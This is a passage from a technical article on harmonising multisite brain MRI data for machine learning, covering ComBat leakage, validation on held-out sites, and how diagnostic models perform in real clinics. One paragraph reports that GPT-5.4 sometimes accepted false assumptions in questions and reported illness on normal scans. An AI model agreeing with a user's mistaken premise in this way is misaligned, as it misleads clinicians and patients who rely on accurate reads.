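Leaving the diagnosis out avoids this leak but can erase the disease. Take the four sites from earlier, with 80% patients at A and B and 20% at C and D, and suppose that all four scanners are identical. If the disease thins the cortex by 0.05 mm, the average is 2.46 mm at A and B and 2.49 mm at C and D. ComBat removes this 0.03 mm difference as if it came from the scanners. In the pooled data, the difference between patients and controls then shrinks from 0.05 to 0.032 mm. The share that survives is

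Σₛ nₛ pₛ (1 − pₛ) / [N p (1 − p)],

where site s has nₛ of the N people, pₛ is its share of patients and p is the overall share. This is 0.64 here, 1 if every site has the same share of patients, and 0 if each site has only patients or only controls. Within a site, the full 0.05 mm remains, because ComBat subtracts the same amount from everyone there.

Rao and colleagues saw a related problem when they predicted age from scans made at two London hospitals, Guy's and Hammersmith. Some of their training samples had a similar age mix at both hospitals, while in others, the biased samples, people scanned at Guy's tended to be older. With the biased samples, adjusting the images for site greatly increased the difference in prediction error between the hospitals. Models that used the unadjusted images showed a slightly smaller difference than they had with the balanced samples.

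### Nieto's experiment

Nieto, Eickhoff and colleagues measured the size of these problems in *Impact of leakage on data harmonization in machine learning pipelines* (preprint 2024, journal version 2026). They took 118 healthy people from each of four studies, chosen so that age depended closely on the study: the ranges were 19 to 26, 27 to 40, 41 to 60 and 61 to 79. A regression predicted age from 3,747 measurements of grey matter. For comparison, they built a second dataset from three studies that each had the same wide range of ages. They did the same for dementia and mild cognitive impairment with two ADNI sites. In the version where diagnosis was linked to site, one site had 100 patients and ten controls and the other had ten patients and 100 controls. In the unlinked version, each site had equal numbers of patients and controls.

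The harmonisation software was neuroHarmonize, which implements ComBat-GAM. "Target" in the table means the age or diagnosis to predict.

| Harmonisation | Age error in years, linked | Age error in years, not linked | Dementia AUC, linked | Dementia AUC, not linked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.20 | 6.31 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Fitted on all data, target preserved | 3.82 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Fitted on training data, target preserved, test labels needed | 4.28 | 6.15 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
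| Fitted on training data, target not preserved | 15.93 | 6.04 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| PrettYharmonize | 4.12 | 6.31 | 0.84 | 0.71 |

When researchers did not preserve age during harmonisation, the model predicted roughly the sample's average age for everyone, so its error was almost 16 years. By the formula above, only about 6% of the age signal remains after the correction in these data. When site and target weren't linked, every method did about as well as no harmonisation.

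PrettYharmonize, the team's own method, avoids needing the test labels by trying every possible label. It corrects a new person's scan once as if the person were a patient and once as if they were a control. One model makes a prediction from each version, and a second model, trained on people with known diagnoses, combines the two predictions into a final one. To predict age, the method tries a range of ages instead of two diagnoses.

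Nieto and colleagues present their method's error of 4.12 years as a success because it nearly matches the errors of the methods that leak. But these results don't show that any of the methods removed site effects. Their cross-validation divided the pooled people into five folds, so every test person came from a site in the training data. Guessing the average age at each person's site would give an error of about 3.5 years, estimated from the spread of ages that the 2024 preprint reports for each site. That is lower than the error of every method in the table. ComBat-GAM needs to know each person's site to correct the scan, so the methods with low errors may have done well by using the site to predict age.

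The dementia results have the same weakness. Labelling everyone at the first site a patient and everyone at the second a control would give a balanced accuracy of 91%, while the uncorrected model reached 74% and PrettYharmonize 77%. In the version where diagnosis was not linked to site, all the methods scored between 65 and 66%. The two versions include different people, so the comparison is rough, but the higher scores in the linked version are more likely due to the site than to better harmonisation.

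A fair test would hold out a whole study, but PrettYharmonize can't currently be tested this way because it depends on neuroHarmonize, which estimates corrections from some people at a site and applies them to others from the same site.

### What the correction leaves behind

Even when ComBat is applied correctly, it can leave enough site information for a model to use. Solanes, Palau and colleagues (2021), in *Biased accuracy in multisite machine-learning studies due to incomplete removal*, removed site effects from both the training and the test data, in simulations and in real scans. The measured accuracy was often still too high and occasionally too low. It became trustworthy only when they also controlled for site in calculating it. They released an R package that does this. Averaging the AUCs of single sites, as the last section recommended, has the same aim.

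When a harmonisation method lowers a model's accuracy, it may have removed a shortcut or damaged the real signal. Solanes, Gosling and colleagues (2023), in *Removing the effects of the site in brain imaging machine-learning*, built a benchmark that separates the two. Some of its datasets contain a real effect and no site effect, so a good method should leave accuracy unchanged. Others contain only a site effect, so accuracy should fall to chance. Each kind has a simple version, with the effect in single features, and a complex version, with the effect in combinations of features.

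Nieto and colleagues ran this benchmark on eight datasets, each with 1,000 simulated people from eight sites. On the four datasets that contain only site effects, a random forest without any correction reached a balanced accuracy of 75–83%, about the same as on the datasets with a real effect. A reader therefore could not tell from these scores alone whether a model had learned a real effect or only site effects.

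With PrettYharmonize, accuracy on the site-only datasets fell to between 52 and 59%, and on the others it changed by at most 1.5 points. This is better evidence for the method than the age experiment, though it didn't remove site effects completely. The worst result, 58.8% on one of the complex datasets, is more than five standard errors above chance.

According to Solanes and colleagues, ComBat removes all the simple site effects, which is enough for lasso, a weighted-sum classifier that uses only some of the features. It leaves complex effects that can still bias a support vector machine. More flexible models therefore need more correction, and deep networks need the most because they can use almost any combination of features. Researchers often train a classifier to identify the site after harmonisation, but its failure doesn't prove that the site effect is gone, because a more flexible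 classifier might succeed.

### Correcting scans from a new site

A hospital that wants to use a trained model has four options. The simplest is to apply the model to its scans as they are. On the ENIGMA depression data, Belov and colleagues found that this worked poorly, but that none of the corrections they tried, including ComBat-GAM and CovBat, worked better.

A hospital can also estimate a correction from its own scans without knowing any diagnoses. Goya-Maldonado and colleagues used ComBat to harmonise the training sites with each other, then adjusted the average and spread of the held-out sites' data to match the harmonised training data. This method needs a batch of scans, so a hospital can't use it for its first patient.

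This correction assumes that the hospital's mix of people resembles the training data. If a disease thins the cortex by 0.05 mm, and patients make up half of the training data but 80% of the hospital's scans, the hospital's average thickness will be 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.015 mm lower than the training average. The correction adds 0.015 mm to everyone, which makes the patients look healthier than they are.

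Subtracting a site's shift moves all of a linear classifier's scores at that site by the same amount. This improves the cut-off but doesn't change how people within the site are ranked, so the AUC there stays the same. Dividing by the site's spread can change the ranking, because it alters how much each feature counts. So ComBat can help at a new site mainly by correcting the cut-off, unless harmonising the training data leads to better weights.

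Neuroharmony, a method that Bayer and colleagues review, corrects a single scan from an unknown site. Its developers computed 68 measures of image quality, such as the contrast-to-noise ratio, condensed them into 20, and trained a random forest to use these to predict the correction that ComBat would have made. The method warns users when a scan's quality lies outside the range of the training scans. But it can only correct for differences that show up in these measures, and the original version works with a fixed set of brain volumes.

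A third option is to scan healthy volunteers at the new hospital and calibrate on them. Nakano, Takamura and colleagues (2020) tried this with data from five Japanese sites in *Enhancing Multi-Center Generalization of Machine Learning-Based Depression Diagnosis From Resting-State fMRI*. They subtracted the effects of age, sex and site, then trained classifiers on 9,316 connections per person from four sites in Hiroshima, each with as many patients as controls. The best classifier was right 73.3% of the time when they left out one person at a time. When they left out a whole site at a time, accuracy was 50% at three of the four, because the classifier gave everyone at each of those sites the same diagnosis.

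The fifth site, near Tokyo, had 47 controls and 15 patients. Nakano and colleagues used some of the controls to estimate the effects of site, age and sex there, then tested the classifier on the patients and an equal number of the remaining controls. They repeated this 100 times with different controls. The classifier no longer gave almost everyone the same diagnosis, but it was right only 54.7% of the time. When they trained and tested it on patients with melancholic depression, a severe and more uniform type, accuracy was 71.9%.

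The second figure is encouraging, but it is based on only 11 patients and 11 controls, so its standard error is almost 10 points. Repeating the draw of controls 100 times doesn't remove the uncertainty from having so few patients. The patients at this site were also 15 years older than the controls on average, and 87% of the controls were men, compared with 60% of the patients. The researchers estimated the effect of age from controls who were mostly in their twenties, so the correction for patients around 40 was an extrapolation, and some of the accuracy may come from age.

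Calibration also needs more volunteers than one might expect. Nakano and colleagues could use at most 32 controls in the test on all patients. With that many, the standard error of a site's estimated shift is 1/√32 = 0.18 standard deviations for each feature, about as large as the smaller differences between bipolar patients and controls in single brain measurements. The errors of many features partly cancel in a classifier's score, unless they are all in the same direction.

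Normative models use local volunteers in a more flexible way. They work like the growth charts that doctors use for children: instead of a corrected thickness, each person gets a score for how far they are from what is normal for their age, sex and site,

z = (y − μ) / √(σ² + σ*²),

where μ is the expected value, σ² the variation between people and σ*² the uncertainty of the prediction. A thickness of 2.30 mm where the model predicts 2.45 mm, with σ = 0.12 and σ* = 0.05, gives z = −1.15. Bayer and colleagues explain that researchers can carry the estimates from existing sites over to a new one as a starting point and update them with local scans, which should require fewer volunteers. They also write that this approach doesn't remove biological differences that are linked to the site. That seems too strong, since the outcome depends on whose scans set the norm. If only healthy people do,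 a site with many patients keeps its disease signal. If patients do too, part of the signal goes into the norm.

Calibrating on local controls removes measurement bias and sampling bias together, because their scans reflect both the scanner and the people the hospital recruits. Scanning the same travelling volunteers at the new hospital and at an existing site isolates the scanner's effect. Nakano and colleagues expect this to work better than their own method. It costs more, and Nieto and colleagues point out that equipment changes over time, so a hospital would have to repeat the scans after an upgrade.

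### Training a network to ignore the site

Researchers can also leave the scans alone and change how the model learns. In adversarial training, one part of a network turns the scan into features, a second part predicts the diagnosis from them, and a third part, the adversary, tries to name the site from the same features. Training adjusts the adversary to get the site right, and adjusts the rest of the network to minimise

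L = L(diagnosis) − λ · L(site),

where each L on the right is the error on that task and λ sets how much the site matters. The network does best if the diagnosis is easy to predict from its features and the site is hard to predict. Dinsdale and colleagues, whose work Bayer and colleagues summarise, used this approach to predict age from scans, with several adversaries for site, sex and other characteristics.

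Adversarial training has the same problem as ComBat when site and diagnosis are linked. At the four example sites, even a network that diagnosed everyone correctly would reveal information about site, because someone who knew only the diagnoses could guess whether a person came from A or B, or from C or D, with 80% accuracy. The penalty would therefore push the network towards worse diagnoses. Bayer and colleagues warn that these methods overcorrect when sites differ in their patients, and advise matching the groups closely. Applying the penalty separately among patients and among controls would avoid this conflict, because everyone within each group has the same diagnosis.

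Other networks change the image itself. They separate a scan's content (the anatomy) from its style (contrast and texture), then redraw the anatomy in the style of a reference site. Bayer and colleagues describe one such network that also worked on images from outside its training data. These networks may also change the anatomy, for instance if all the scans in one style come from older people.

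A more recent method, from *Harmonizing 10,000 connectomes* (2025), applies a similar idea to connectomes, which are maps of the connections between brain regions. The researchers train a network to rebuild each connectome from a compressed version plus a code for the site. They then replace every site's code with that of HABS-HD, their largest collection from a single site, and the network outputs 12 measures of each person's connections as if everyone had been scanned there. They compare this method with ComBat, which they set to preserve cognitive status, age and sex. Preserving cognitive status suits a study of group differences, but it causes the leak described above if anyone uses the ComBat results to predict cognitive impairment.

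All these networks learn to ignore the differences between the sites they were trained on, but a new scanner may differ in other ways. To find out whether they help at a new hospital, researchers have to hold out whole sites when training both the harmonising network and the diagnostic model.

### Did ComBat erase signs of depression?

In the ENIGMA depression data, accuracy in the test that mixed cohorts fell to about 52% after ComBat, roughly the same as on held-out sites. Belov and colleagues conclude that the higher scores before correction came from site effects. They had set ComBat to preserve differences related to age, sex and head size but not diagnosis, and they acknowledge that it may also have removed weak signs of depression.

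We can use the formula for the surviving signal to estimate how much ComBat could have removed. Given the numbers of patients and controls in the 30 cohorts, about 85% of a real difference between the two groups would survive if depression had the same effect everywhere. A model that was 64% accurate because of real signs of depression would then still be about 62% accurate, so this kind of overcorrection can't explain the fall to 52%.

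Belov and colleagues' balanced test points the same way, since it lowered accuracy almost as far without changing a single brain measurement.

For patients on antidepressants, balanced accuracy on held-out sites was 56.0% without ComBat and 48.3% with it. Medicated patients are very unevenly spread over the cohorts, so adjusting each held-out site to the training average could have removed a real difference. The score without ComBat could also have been slightly too high, for example if mostly medicated cohorts had similar scanners. Belov and colleagues do not consider the change significant, and scores in most other subgroups changed by three points or less.

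Goya-Maldonado and colleagues' results on detailed cortical maps suggest that ComBat removed too little of the site effects for some models. With sites mixed across folds, ComBat lowered the balanced accuracy of their support vector machine from 55.1% to 47.8%, but lowered that of their deep network, DenseNet, only from 57.8% to 56.1%. On held-out sites, DenseNet scored 50.8% after ComBat. A real sign of depression should have helped at new sites too, so DenseNet's five-point advantage with mixed sites more likely comes from site effects in combinations of features, which ComBat doesn't correct.

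The evidence therefore suggests that ComBat mainly removed bias from the depression data. Researchers could test this directly by adding an artificial disease effect of known size to some of the healthy people's measurements, in the same proportion in each cohort as the real patients, and checking how much of it a classifier still detects after ComBat.

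## Does success on held-out sites predict performance in a clinic?

A good leave-one-site-out score is evidence that a model will work at another research site. It is weaker evidence that the model will work in a clinic, because the held-out site chooses its participants and scans in much the same way as the training sites, even if its scanner differs. Research sites recruit volunteers, prefer patients whose diagnosis is clear, turn away many people with a second illness, compare patients with healthy people, and discard bad scans.

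### Patients in research and patients in clinics

In *Pre-trained MRI-based Alzheimer's disease classification models to classify memory clinic patients* (2020), de Vos, Schouten and colleagues tested how well models for Alzheimer's disease work on ordinary patients. They trained the models on 76 patients and 173 healthy controls from one Austrian centre, then applied them to patients from four Dutch memory clinics. Of the Dutch patients, 61 had Alzheimer's disease, 61 had mild cognitive impairment (a measurable decline that falls short of dementia), and 67 complained of memory problems but met the criteria for neither.

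The Dutch clinic patients were much harder to tell apart than the Austrian patients and controls. On a common 30-point test of memory and orientation, the Austrian controls averaged 27.5 and the Austrian patients 20.4, a gap of 7.1 points. In the Dutch clinics, people with memory complaints averaged 28.2 and people with Alzheimer's disease 24.0, a gap of 4.2. The clinic sample was still less varied than the patients a clinic normally sees, because the researchers left out patients whose impairment had another cause, such as vascular or frontotemporal dementia.

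*Accuracy of MRI Classification Algorithms in a Tertiary Memory Center* (2020) used a routine cohort that included such patients. Three neurologists chose among ten diagnoses for each person, including Lewy body dementia, three kinds of progressive language loss, and depression. A classifier that can output only "Alzheimer's" or "healthy" cannot be correct for most of these diagnoses.

Performance also depends on the stage of the disease. *A computational model to describe multi-regional brain architecture during neurodegeneration* tested a model on an Australian study that scanned the same people repeatedly. The AUC was 0.76 on their first scans and 0.93 on their last. Clinics mostly need help at the first scan, so a test set full of advanced cases will make a model look more useful than it is.

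Clinical scans are also more varied than research scans, though how much this matters depends on the clinic. At the memory centre, poor scans and software failures ruled out only seven of 282 patients. *Automatic quality control of brain T1-weighted magnetic resonance images* (2021) describes a messier archive from a large hospital, with cropped images, scans with so much motion that the brain is unrecognisable, and many scans made after an injection of gadolinium, a contrast agent. The information stored with the image doesn't reliably show whether the patient received gadolinium. Doctors order it for some suspected illnesses and not for others, so a model could use its effect on the image as a shortcut, as it can with differences between scanners.

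### A depression marker at five new sites

Yamashita, Sakai and colleagues in Japan ran one of the better tests of a psychiatric model outside its training data. In *Generalizable brain network markers of major depressive disorder across multiple imaging sites* (2020), they trained a lasso classifier on resting-state connections from 713 people at four sites, 149 of them with depression. Their group had earlier sent nine travelling volunteers to 12 sites, and they used those volunteers' scans to subtract each scanner's measurement bias. They then applied the finished classifier to 521 people, 236 of them patients, from five other sites.

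The model had an AUC of 0.74 and an accuracy of 66% both in cross-validation on the first dataset and at the new sites. Labeling everyone healthy would have been correct for 55% of people at the new sites. Unlike the models in the ENIGMA study of depression, this one works at sites it wasn't trained on, at least for telling patients from healthy volunteers.

The AUC overstates how useful the classifier would be to a psychiatrist, for several reasons. Yamashita and colleagues harmonised the new sites with ComBat, which improved the results significantly but requires a batch of scans from each site. At the four new Japanese sites, 143 of the 185 patients were taking antidepressants. The researchers doubt that the drugs explain the result, because the classifier also recognised 21 of the 30 patients with milder symptoms, who took fewer antidepressants. But 19 of those 30 were still taking them,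 and with so few patients the accuracy has a standard error of about eight percentage points.

The classifier also labelled 76% of people with schizophrenia as depressed. Yamashita and colleagues take this as a sign that the two disorders share some biology. It could also come from medication, or from anything else that distinguishes psychiatric patients from healthy volunteers. Either way, the classifier would be little help in choosing between the two diagnoses. Yamashita and colleagues note that experienced clinicians can easily tell a depressed person from a healthy one, and that the hard part is distinguishing between disorders such as depression and bipolar disorder.

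### How common the illness is

Sensitivity is the share of ill people a test labels correctly, and specificity is the share of people without the illness it labels correctly. The depression classifier's sensitivity was 72% in both datasets, and its specificity was 65% in the first and 61% in the second. But its positive predictive value, the share of positive results that were right, was 34% in the first and 60% in the second, because patients made up 21% of the first dataset and 45% of the second.

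Suppose a test has a sensitivity and a specificity of 75%. Among 1,000 people of whom half are ill, it correctly flags 375 of the 500 ill people and wrongly flags 125 of the 500 others, so 375 of 500 positive results are right, or 75%. If only one in ten is ill, it flags 75 of the 100 ill people and 225 of the 900 others. Now 75 of 300 positive results are right, or 25%. In general,

positive predictive value = sens · π / [sens · π + (1 − spec) · (1 − π)],

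where π is the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the illness.

| People with the illness | Positive results that are right | Negative results that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 75% |
| 20% | 43% | 92% |
| 10% | 25% | 96% |
| 2% | 6% | 99% |

The last column is less reassuring than it looks, because at a prevalence of 2%, telling everyone they are healthy is right 98% of the time. Most research collections have roughly equal numbers of patients and controls, so researchers who quote a predictive value from one should recalculate it for the prevalence in the clinic they have in mind.

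If the depression classifier performed as it did at the new sites, 17% of its positive results would be correct in a clinic where one person in ten is depressed. Yamashita and colleagues expect a higher figure in practice because depression is more common among people who come to a hospital. It is more common there, but most people without depression in a psychiatric clinic aren't healthy, and the 61% specificity was measured in healthy volunteers. If the classifier labels other psychiatric patients as depressed as often as it did people with schizophrenia, its specificity in the clinic will be far lower.

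### Ranking, cut-off and calibration

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 70 of every 100 people who get a score of 0.7 are ill. A change in prevalence breaks calibration even when the model ranks people exactly as well as before. If prevalence is the only thing that has changed, and the model was calibrated in its training data, the repair is simple:

new log-odds = old log-odds + log [π₍clinic₎ / (1 − π₍clinic₎)] − log [π₍training₎ / (1 − π₍training₎)].

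If a model was trained on equal numbers of ill and healthy people but is used where one person in ten is ill, the correction is to add log(1/9) = −2.20 to the log-odds of its score. A score of 0.75 has log-odds of 1.10, so the corrected log-odds are −1.10, which is a probability of 0.25.

Scanners and patients usually change too, so hospitals need a more general correction. They can fit new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds to local patients whose diagnoses they know. The constant a corrects scores that are all too high or too low, and b corrects scores that are too extreme or too cautious. As long as b is positive, the order of the patients and the AUC stay the same. Recalibration can therefore correct the probabilities from a model that ranks patients well, but it can't fix poor ranking.

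Recalibrating the model takes more local patients than one might expect. With 100 patients, ten of them ill, the standard error of the intercept a is at least 1/√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.33 in log-odds. A person whose true risk is 25% could easily get an estimate between 19% and 32%. Estimating the slope b as well adds uncertainty.

*Generalizable, Reproducible, and Neuroscientifically Interpretable Imaging Biomarkers for Alzheimer's Disease* reports both leave-one-site-out validation and a test across separate collections, using scans from several of the study's own centres and from ADNI. Holding out each of the study's own centres in turn gave an average accuracy of 90.9% at telling patients from healthy people. Training on ADNI and testing on all the study's own centres gave 87%. The share of patients labelled correctly fell from 87% to 79%, while the share of controls labelled correctly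 stayed at 96%.

In the opposite direction, when the researchers trained the model on their own centres and tested it on ADNI, it correctly labelled 88% of patients and 85% of controls. Errors were therefore mostly among patients in one direction and slightly more common among controls in the other, as they would be if scores were generally lower in one collection than in the other. A new cut-off wouldn't recover all the lost performance, because the AUC on the researchers' own centres also fell, from 0.940 to 0.913.

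When AUCs are close to 1, a small drop in AUC can mean a large loss of accuracy, so a misplaced cut-off may explain less of that loss than it seems to. *Interpretable machine learning for dementia*, a systematic review, describes a model by Qiu and colleagues that combined scans with age, sex and cognitive scores. Its accuracy was 96.8% on the original data, 93.2% in an Australian study and 85.2% in an American one, with AUCs of 0.996, 0.974 and 0.954. If the two groups being distinguished are the same size and their scores follow bell curves with equal spread, the best possible accuracy is 97% at an AUC of 0.996 and 88% at 0.954. A misplaced cut-off would then explain only about three of the 12 points lost in the American study, and the rest would come from the model ranking people less accurately.

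### Alzheimer's models outside their research data

Lu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for AD Risk Screening and Progression Prediction*, tested a classifier in a new country after it had done well on held-out sites. They first trained the network on scans from more than 200 sites or scanners, then trained it to classify Alzheimer's disease using ADNI data, holding out whole sites for validation. Its AUC was above 0.96 on ADNI and three other datasets, all from the United States, Canada or Australia. When they applied it without retraining to a study of older people at Xuanwu Hospital in Beijing, the AUC was 0.913.

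The best cut-off in Beijing was 0.38 instead of 0.50, and at 0.38 the classifier recognised 95.2% of people with Alzheimer's disease. This figure is probably a little optimistic, because Lu and colleagues chose the cut-off on the same people. Choosing it on half of them and testing on the other half would have been fairer. All the scans came from one scanner, so this is a test at one new site. The AUC compares Alzheimer's disease with normal cognition, but 428 of the 722 participants were in neither group at the start of the study. They had mild cognitive impairment or worries about their memory.

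Lu and colleagues did use these people to test whether the classifier could predict the disease. Of the scans taken two to three years before a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, 90.5% scored above the cut-off. This figure covers only people who later developed the disease, so it doesn't show how many people who did not were also flagged.

*Alzheimer's AI Models Face Real World Drop* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study in *Clinical Neuroradiology* that also tested Alzheimer's models on patients, in this case at a National Health Service trust in south London. The study applied two published models, which use the volumes of brain regions, to 711 people with Alzheimer's disease, 281 with mild cognitive impairment and 255 others without cognitive complaints. The model that separates Alzheimer's disease from normal cognition had a balanced accuracy of 87.7% in its original test and 81.5% in London.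 It often misclassified people as having Alzheimer's disease when their hippocampus, which shrinks early in the disease, had shrunk for other reasons.

The second model distinguishes between all three groups, where guessing would score 33%. Its accuracy fell only from 55.3% to 54.6%, but it was low to begin with.

Yesil describes the models as stable across scanners because 87.1% of 93 people got the same result from a 1.5-tesla and a 3-tesla scan, but the other 12 got different results. The London controls also had no cognitive complaints, so even this test was easier in one respect than use in a memory clinic.

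De Vos and colleagues cite earlier work in which combining structural, diffusion and functional scans improved the separation of Alzheimer's patients from healthy people. That advantage also didn't carry over to the Dutch memory clinics, where structural scans did best and adding the other two kinds didn't help. The clinic results may even overstate performance, because the researchers harmonised the four clinics' data with ComBat and entered each person's diagnosis as an effect to preserve, which leaks the label into the measurements.

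Models that predict who will develop dementia would be more useful than models that recognise it. *Limited generalizability and high risk of bias in multivariable models* reviews models that make this prediction for people with mild cognitive impairment, and finds that they generalise poorly and are at high risk of bias. *Robust and interpretable AI-guided marker for early dementia prediction* describes a promising design that uses only cognitive tests and a measure of grey-matter loss, which both research studies and clinics collect. It reports an AUC of 0.84 and tests the model's predictions on patients from memory clinics in Britain and Singapore. Restricting a model to measurements that clinics already make removes one obstacle to using it there, whatever its algorithm.

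### Predicting abilities and recovery

Scans can also carry information about people who have no diagnosis. Neuroscience News' *Building Better Brain Imaging Models for Broader Clinical Use* reports that Brendan Adkinson and colleagues at Yale trained models to predict language ability and executive function (planning and self-control) from functional connections. Their three American datasets covered 1,291, 1,110 and 428 young people and differed in age, ethnicity, symptoms, scanner settings and tests of ability. They trained on one dataset, tested on the other two, and deliberately did not harmonise the data.

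The predictions carried over from one collection to another. For two of the three collections, the best predictions came from a model trained on a different collection, not from cross-validation within the same one. For the smallest collection, this may be because the others had more people to train on. That explanation works less well for the second, with 1,110 people, since the largest had only 181 more. The researchers suggest that varied training data help. The models did well by the standards of brain imaging research, which are much lower than those for a decision about a patient. Ability also varies continuously across healthy people, so recruitment can't create the kind of dependence between site and label that affects diagnostic models.

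Predicting who will recover from depression has gone worse. *Examining factors related to low performance of predicting remission* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) used a single-site trial in which 78 patients had a known outcome after eight weeks and 29 had recovered. It combined more than 600 measurements from structural scans with questionnaires and clinical data. Accuracy and AUC were above 0.80 in repeated cross-validation, but the approach failed on 147 patients from EMBARC, a separate trial at four American centres.

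The first result was likely to be too high because it came from so few patients and so many measurements. The two trials may also have numbered the questionnaire items differently, so that the model received scores for the wrong items. The median score for feelings of unreality was 0 in the first trial and 3 in EMBARC, and the median for obsessive and compulsive symptoms was 0 in the first trial and 2 in EMBARC. Depressed outpatients rarely have such symptoms so severely. Wang and colleagues looked mainly at differences between the centres. A hospital that installs a model also risks mismatched items if its records use another version of a scale.

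Predicting remission is also a weak basis for choosing a treatment. In the first trial, 34% of patients on the antidepressant reached remission, compared with 40% on placebo. A model that predicted remission perfectly would identify patients who get better, but not necessarily those the drug helps.

### Models trained on routine scans

If research data are too tidy, one remedy is to train on everything a hospital scans. In *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*, Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025) at the University of Michigan trained a model called Prima on about 221,000 MRI studies and the radiologists' reports. They tested it on all 29,435 people who had a brain MRI in the health system over the following year. The average AUC over 52 diagnoses was 0.92 when the model also received the reason for the scan, and 0.90 without it.

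This solves several of the problems above, because the patients had mixed illnesses, the scans were of ordinary quality, and each diagnosis was as common as it is in practice. But the test patients came from the same health system as the training patients, so in cross-validation terms the test used new people at known sites. The year's delay doesn't change this, since it lets the scanners and patient population drift a little but doesn't replace them.

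The group's next model, NeuroVFM, learned from about 567,000 MRI and CT studies without their radiology reports. According to *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* (AZoLifeSciences, 2026), which covers the *Nature Medicine* study, the researchers ran it for a week on more than 1,100 new scans as they arrived. A system built on NeuroVFM sorted urgent from non-urgent cases with 92.6% accuracy, compared with 71.2% for one built on GPT-5. Since 155 patients had a critical finding, calling every scan non-urgent would have been right about 86% of the time. Sensitivity is therefore more informative than accuracy. NeuroVFM's reports missed the critical finding in 21 of the 155 patients, a sensitivity of about 86%, plus or minus roughly five points.

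In November 2026 the group introduced Neuro-VL, which answers questions about a scan and writes reports (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026, *A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging*). They trained it on more than 900,000 studies from the same health system and tested it on later patients there and on 24 public datasets from 21 countries. Averaged over 17 combinations of task and data, its accuracy on multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions was 15.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's.

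Neuro-VL therefore works far outside Michigan, but this comparison between models doesn't measure how much accuracy any of them loses at a new hospital. The questions for the public datasets also differ from those for the Michigan patients. Where a public dataset outlined each lesion, Zhao and colleagues asked only about lesions larger than that dataset's median, which are easier to see. They say their tests can't fully cover changing populations, protocols and workflows.

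A model used in a hospital also receives text, which can mislead it just as a different scanner can. When a question wrongly assumed that a normal scan showed an illness, GPT-5.4 avoided inventing one 64% of the time, compared with 88% when the question was neutral. Neuro-VL, which was trained on examples that corrected false assumptions, scored about 96% on both kinds of question. Referral notes often contain a suspected diagnosis, so a model that agrees with them could look accurate in a test on past records and add nothing to what the doctor already thought.

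*The reliability of a deep learning model in clinical out-of-distribution MRI data* offers some direct evidence that broad clinical training narrows the loss at new hospitals. It found that training on a wider range of scanners and protocols improved performance on unfamiliar clinical data, and it concluded that a study needs several external cohorts for a reliable result. A proper test of the Michigan approach would train one model on scans from a single health system and another on the same number of scans from many, then compare both at hospitals that supplied no training scans to either.

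The Michigan models mostly find tumours, strokes, bleeding and other abnormalities a radiologist can see, and their training labels come from radiologists' reports. Their success is weak evidence that the same approach would work for depression or autism, where radiologists usually report a normal brain.

### Approval and scanner upgrades

A model that passes all these tests can still fail later. Yamashita and colleagues point out that once a regulator has approved a marker as a medical device, its developers can't add new hospitals to its training data. They therefore consider it more realistic to harmonise new sites separately and leave the marker unchanged. Local recalibration raises a similar problem because it changes the results an approved device gives. To avoid surprises, developers could fix the recalibration procedure in advance and test it as part of the model. In a leave-one-site-out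 test, they would recalibrate the model on the first 50 patients from each held-out site and score it only on the rest.

*Clinical validation of artificial intelligence-based single-subject morphometry without normative reference database* (2025) notes that a standard method for finding brain shrinkage in individual patients is sensitive to the scanner and to details of the pulse sequence. A scanner upgrade can therefore make a familiar hospital effectively a new site for a model, so the model needs another check afterwards.

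A hospital can detect a problem after a scanner upgrade most quickly by monitoring the model's scores. The average score of the first 100 patients after the upgrade has a standard error of 0.1 standard deviations, so a shift of 0.3 standard deviations from the average of thousands of earlier patients would stand out within weeks. A change in which patients are referred, for example after a new clinic opens nearby, could also shift the average. Scanning about ten staff members before and after the upgrade distinguishes the two causes, because the same people should get the same scores.

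Neither check can detect that the model ranks patients less well than before, because that requires confirmed diagnoses. With 50 patients and 50 people without the illness, an AUC of 0.75 has a standard error of about 0.05, and with 200 of each it is still 0.024. The hospital would need hundreds of confirmed cases to establish a fall from 0.75 to 0.70, which for dementia could mean years of follow-up. Until then, it could treat the model's results after a major upgrade as provisional.

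### Ranking the evidence

The kinds of test in the table differ in how much is new to the model, and each usually gives stronger evidence for clinical use than the one above it.

| Test | What is new to the model | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Random split of pooled research data | People | Other sites |
| Leave-one-site-out validation | People and sites | Other collections, and the finished model |
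| Finished model on a separate research collection | People, sites, protocols and recruitment | Patients with other illnesses, realistic prevalence |
| Finished model on past records of a clinic that contributed no training data | Also the mix of illnesses and the quality of scans | Whether it works on patients as they arrive |
| The same clinic's new patients, with doctors unaware of the results | Also the working conditions of the hospital | Whether it improves decisions |
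| Randomised trial in which some doctors use the model | Also the doctors' reactions | Whether other hospitals would benefit |

The order holds only if the clinic is new to the model. NeuroVFM's week-long test was prospective, but it took place in the health system that supplied the training scans, so it did not show how the model performs at a new site. The depression classifier had the opposite weakness. It was tested at five new sites, but its only comparison group was healthy volunteers. Thirty varied sites held out in turn can also be better evidence than one external hospital with a single scanner. A separate dataset recruited in the same way as the first, from the same kind of university hospital, adds less evidence than its place in the table suggests.
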